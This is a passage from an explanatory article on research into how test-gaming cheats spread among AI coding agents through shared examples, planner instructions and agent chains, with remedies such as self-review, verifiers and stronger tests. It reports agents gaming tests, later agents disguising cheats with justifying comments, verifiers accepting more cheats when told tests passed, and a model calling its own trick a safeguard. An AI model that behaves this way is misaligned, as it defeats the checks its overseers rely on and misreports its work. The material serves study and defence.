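| Qwen3.8-27B | 16.4% | 59.9% | 5.7% | 5.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.8% | 19.2% | 0.4% | 13.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 24.9% | 0.0% | – |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 0.0% | 0.9% | 0.0% | 37.2% |

The columns are not directly comparable. Direct copying and shared memory are measured as shares of submissions. The feedback column counts problems with at least one cheat after a failed first attempt, and some of its figures varied by more than 15 points between runs. The planning column counts problems with at least one cheat in up to 16 attempts.

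A model's score in one test doesn't predict its score in another. GPT-5.5 almost never copied a cheat on its first attempt, but cheated on a quarter of the problems where that attempt had failed. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B ignored the cheats in its examples but carried out many plans that included instructions to cheat. It may have been able to follow instructions but unable to work out the trick from code alone.

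It is surprising that the cheat spread through plans, because Hu and colleagues had trained the source only to write code. About 72% of its plans included instructions for the coder to cheat. With an ordinary planner, no model cheated on more than 1% of the problems.

Copying also depended on the form of the cheat. Opus 4.7 copied the Qwen-based source's cheat, whose code resembled reusable test support, in 84.9% of its submissions. It copied the Gemma-based source's cheat, whose code looked unrelated to the task, in 18.6%. Sources that had only read the documents, or had only gone through the reinforcement learning, caused almost no copying.

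### After the source has left

Hu and colleagues next tested whether a cheat survives without the source agent that introduced it. They arranged six agents running the same model in a chain. The first saw the source agent's accepted submissions, and each later agent saw only those of the agent before it.

On the full set of problems, honest solutions generally diluted the cheats along the chain. On hard problems, which a given model solved alone in at most half of eight attempts, cheating persisted in several chains. In the chains that began with the Gemma-based source, Gemini 3.1 Pro cheated more as the chain went on.

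Later agents also made the cheats more convincing by placing the cheating code inside otherwise normal programs and adding comments that justified it. When Hu and colleagues used the sixth Gemini agent as a new source, other models copied it far more than they had copied the original. With ten examples, Qwen3-235B's copying rate rose from 15.6% to 87.1%, and Gemini 3.5 Flash's from 19.1% to 59.8%. GPT-5.5 still copied the cheat in only 1.4% of its submissions.

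The researchers estimated *R* from how often an agent cheated when one of its five examples was a cheat and how often it passed when all five were honest. For Gemini 3.1 Pro on hard problems, *R* was 3.40 (95% range 1.44 to 6.34) when the cheat came with a justifying comment and below 1 when it didn't. *R* was also below 1 for Gemini 3.1 Pro on the full set and for Gemini 3.5 Flash on both sets, and in these three cases the cheats declined along the chain.

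A better test is to change *u* and see whether the outcome changes as predicted. Hu and colleagues did this by mixing known honest solutions into the pool of candidate submissions. If these make up a share π of the candidates, the factor becomes

*R* = (1 − π)*k*θ / [(1 − π)*u* + π]

In the earlier hard-task example, *R* falls to 1 when one candidate in six is a known honest solution. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the formula gave a threshold of about 53%. Cheating grew without added honest solutions, persisted at 36%, and declined at 53% and 69%. At 69%, all three chains had stopped passing on cheats by the third agent. Three chains per condition are too few to confirm the exact threshold, but the results are good evidence that honest solutions can stop a cheat from spreading.

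A related experiment shows the same danger on hard problems. A fresh agent saw four candidate solutions and their test results, one from a cheating source and three from honest agents, and wrote the final answer. When at least one honest candidate had passed, the final answer was almost never a cheat. When none had, Opus 4.7 submitted a cheat in up to 43% of cases and Gemini 3.1 Pro in up to 35%.

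### Where the premises fail

The formula for *R* assumes that agents see a random sample of accepted work, but real systems usually favour work that looks successful. Hu and colleagues had an orchestrator, an agent that assigns tasks to others, choose among four coders based on their past submissions and test results. Several orchestrators chose the cheating coder more often than an honest version of the same model. In a system that shares submissions, this would expose the other agents to more cheats. If agents saw cheats twice as often as in a random sample, *R* would double, and its value for the easy tasks in the example would rise from 0.6 to about 1.25.

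The formula also assumes that agents respond to a cheat in the same way in every round. This was not true in the Gemini chain, where θ rose as the comments became more persuasive. A developer who measured *R* using cheats without comments would have wrongly predicted that the cheats would die out. Even when *R* is below 1, cheats can still spread if many are already present, since several together may persuade an agent that would ignore one.

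The weakest premise is that agents never cheat without an example. It held for the two Gemini models in Hu and colleagues' measurements, but these covered only three tricks. It clearly fails elsewhere. A third of Vaid's agents cheated without an example in the first round. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), agents building machine-learning models could take an optional shortcut, and AI judges classified 57.1% of the results as reward hacking, although no peer had shown the agents how to cheat.

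In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) tested current coding models on difficult repairs to large open-source projects, after removing the answers from the environment. Nearly every model searched at least once for an existing answer instead of working one out. These attempts were rare on easy problems and more common on hard ones.

If some agents cheat without having seen a cheat, the share of cheats can no longer fall to zero. Suppose 2% of agents cheat after seeing only honest work and 10% cheat after seeing at least one cheat. Without copying, cheats would make up 2.4% of accepted work on the easy tasks and about 6% on the hard ones. With copying, they settle at about 4% and 20%. Copying therefore multiplies the cheats that agents invent, even when *R* is below 1, and especially on hard tasks. If agents also invent more cheats on hard tasks, as Gui's results suggest, the difference between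 hard and easy tasks will be larger.

### Self-review and verifier agents

Hu and colleagues tested two remedies on agents that followed the Qwen-based source's plans. One was self-review, in which the coder had to check each attempt before submitting it. The prompt asked whether the code solved the problem or only got past the tests, and told the coder to rewrite code that only got past the tests. Self-review reduced cheating for every model, but most models still cheated on some problems. It also requires another model response for every attempt.

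A model may also judge its own cheating too leniently. In a separate test, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B correctly identified the tricks as cheating when asked about someone else's code. When asked about using the same trick itself, it sometimes described the trick as a safeguard against cheating.

The other remedy was a verifier, a separate agent that accepts or rejects each submission. Verifiers blocked most cheats. When a rejection also sent the planner and coder back to try again, several verifiers reduced the share of delivered cheats to zero or nearly zero. But even these rejected some genuine solutions, and each rejection could trigger up to four more attempts.

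In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, Farrag (2026) tested six current models as reviewers of short programs. They rejected 10.6% of the correct programs when they gave only a verdict, and 16.0% when they also had to explain the fault and propose a fix. Many of these "correct" programs turned out to have real faults, and with the labels corrected, the rates fell to 3.7% and 5.9%. The reviewers accepted only about 1% of faulty programs. In *RTLReviewBench* (2026), which covers hardware designs, twelve models rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct designs.

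False rejections also help a cheat spread, because they remove honest work that would dilute it. Hu and colleagues show that a verifier multiplies *R* by *a*/*b* if it accepts a share *a* of the cheats and a share *b* of the honest submissions. On the hard tasks, where *R* is 1.7, a verifier that accepts 30% of cheats and 94% of honest work lowers *R* to about 0.5. If it accepts only 41% of honest work, *R* is 1.2 and the cheat still spreads.

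This calculation assumes that agents never see rejected submissions. It doesn't hold if rejected cheats stay in the record, as they did in Vaid's experiment with an AI reviewer.

Most verifiers also accepted more cheats when Hu and colleagues told them that all tests had passed, which is true of every successful cheat. More detailed evidence may be harmless. When Farrag showed reviewers what a program returned for each example in its requirements, alongside the expected value, they accepted slightly fewer faulty programs. However, those programs were not written to deceive, so the reviewers had an easier job than a verifier looking for cheats.

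The more direct remedy is to repair the tests so that the cheat no longer earns the reward. Hu and colleagues recommend checking final submissions with a program that doesn't share the original tests' weaknesses. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) audited 1,968 tasks in five benchmarks for command-line agents and found that current models could cheat on 323 of them (16%) when given only the task description. They propose an automated loop to strengthen the tests instead of patching each task by hand.

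### Why the models rank differently in the two studies

In Hu and colleagues' experiments, Claude models were among those that copied most often and GPT-5.5 was among those that copied least, while in Vaid's, Claude resisted copying and the OpenAI models copied. One reason for the difference is that the two studies tested different model versions. In Hu and colleagues' results, direct copying fell from 84.9% for Opus 4.7 to 17.4% for Opus 5, which makes a rate of zero for the later Opus 5.5 less surprising.

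The instructions also differed. Vaid's agents had an explicit rule against cheating and the option to abort. In Hu and colleagues' direct-copying test, the agents had neither, and their instructions introduced the examples as a team library of solutions that had passed. A model that follows explicit rules closely could resist the cheat in Vaid's study and copy it in Hu's. Rules don't help every model, though. In *BAITBENCH*, DeepSeek V4 Pro cheated 8.3 percentage points more often when instructed to produce valid results.

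The pressure to cheat also differed, because Hu and colleagues' agents could pass by solving the problem, while Vaid's could pass only by cheating. GPT-5.5's jump from 0.4% to 24.9% after a failed attempt suggests that this pressure matters a great deal for OpenAI's models. The kinds of cheating differed as well, since Vaid counted code tailored to a faulty test, which Hu and colleagues' three-trick measure would miss.

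A low copying rate can also reflect a lack of skill, as Hu and colleagues note, though Vaid considers that an unlikely explanation for Opus 5.5. Good behaviour when working alone doesn't predict resistance to copying. Claude Opus 4.5 never cheated in the single-agent tests of *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026). In Hu and colleagues' study, Opus 4.7 never cheated with an honest planner, but it copied the cheat in most of its submissions once it had seen ten examples. To find out whether a model will spread cheats, a developer has to test it with other agents' work in view, on tasks as hard as the real ones and with the instructions it will receive in use.
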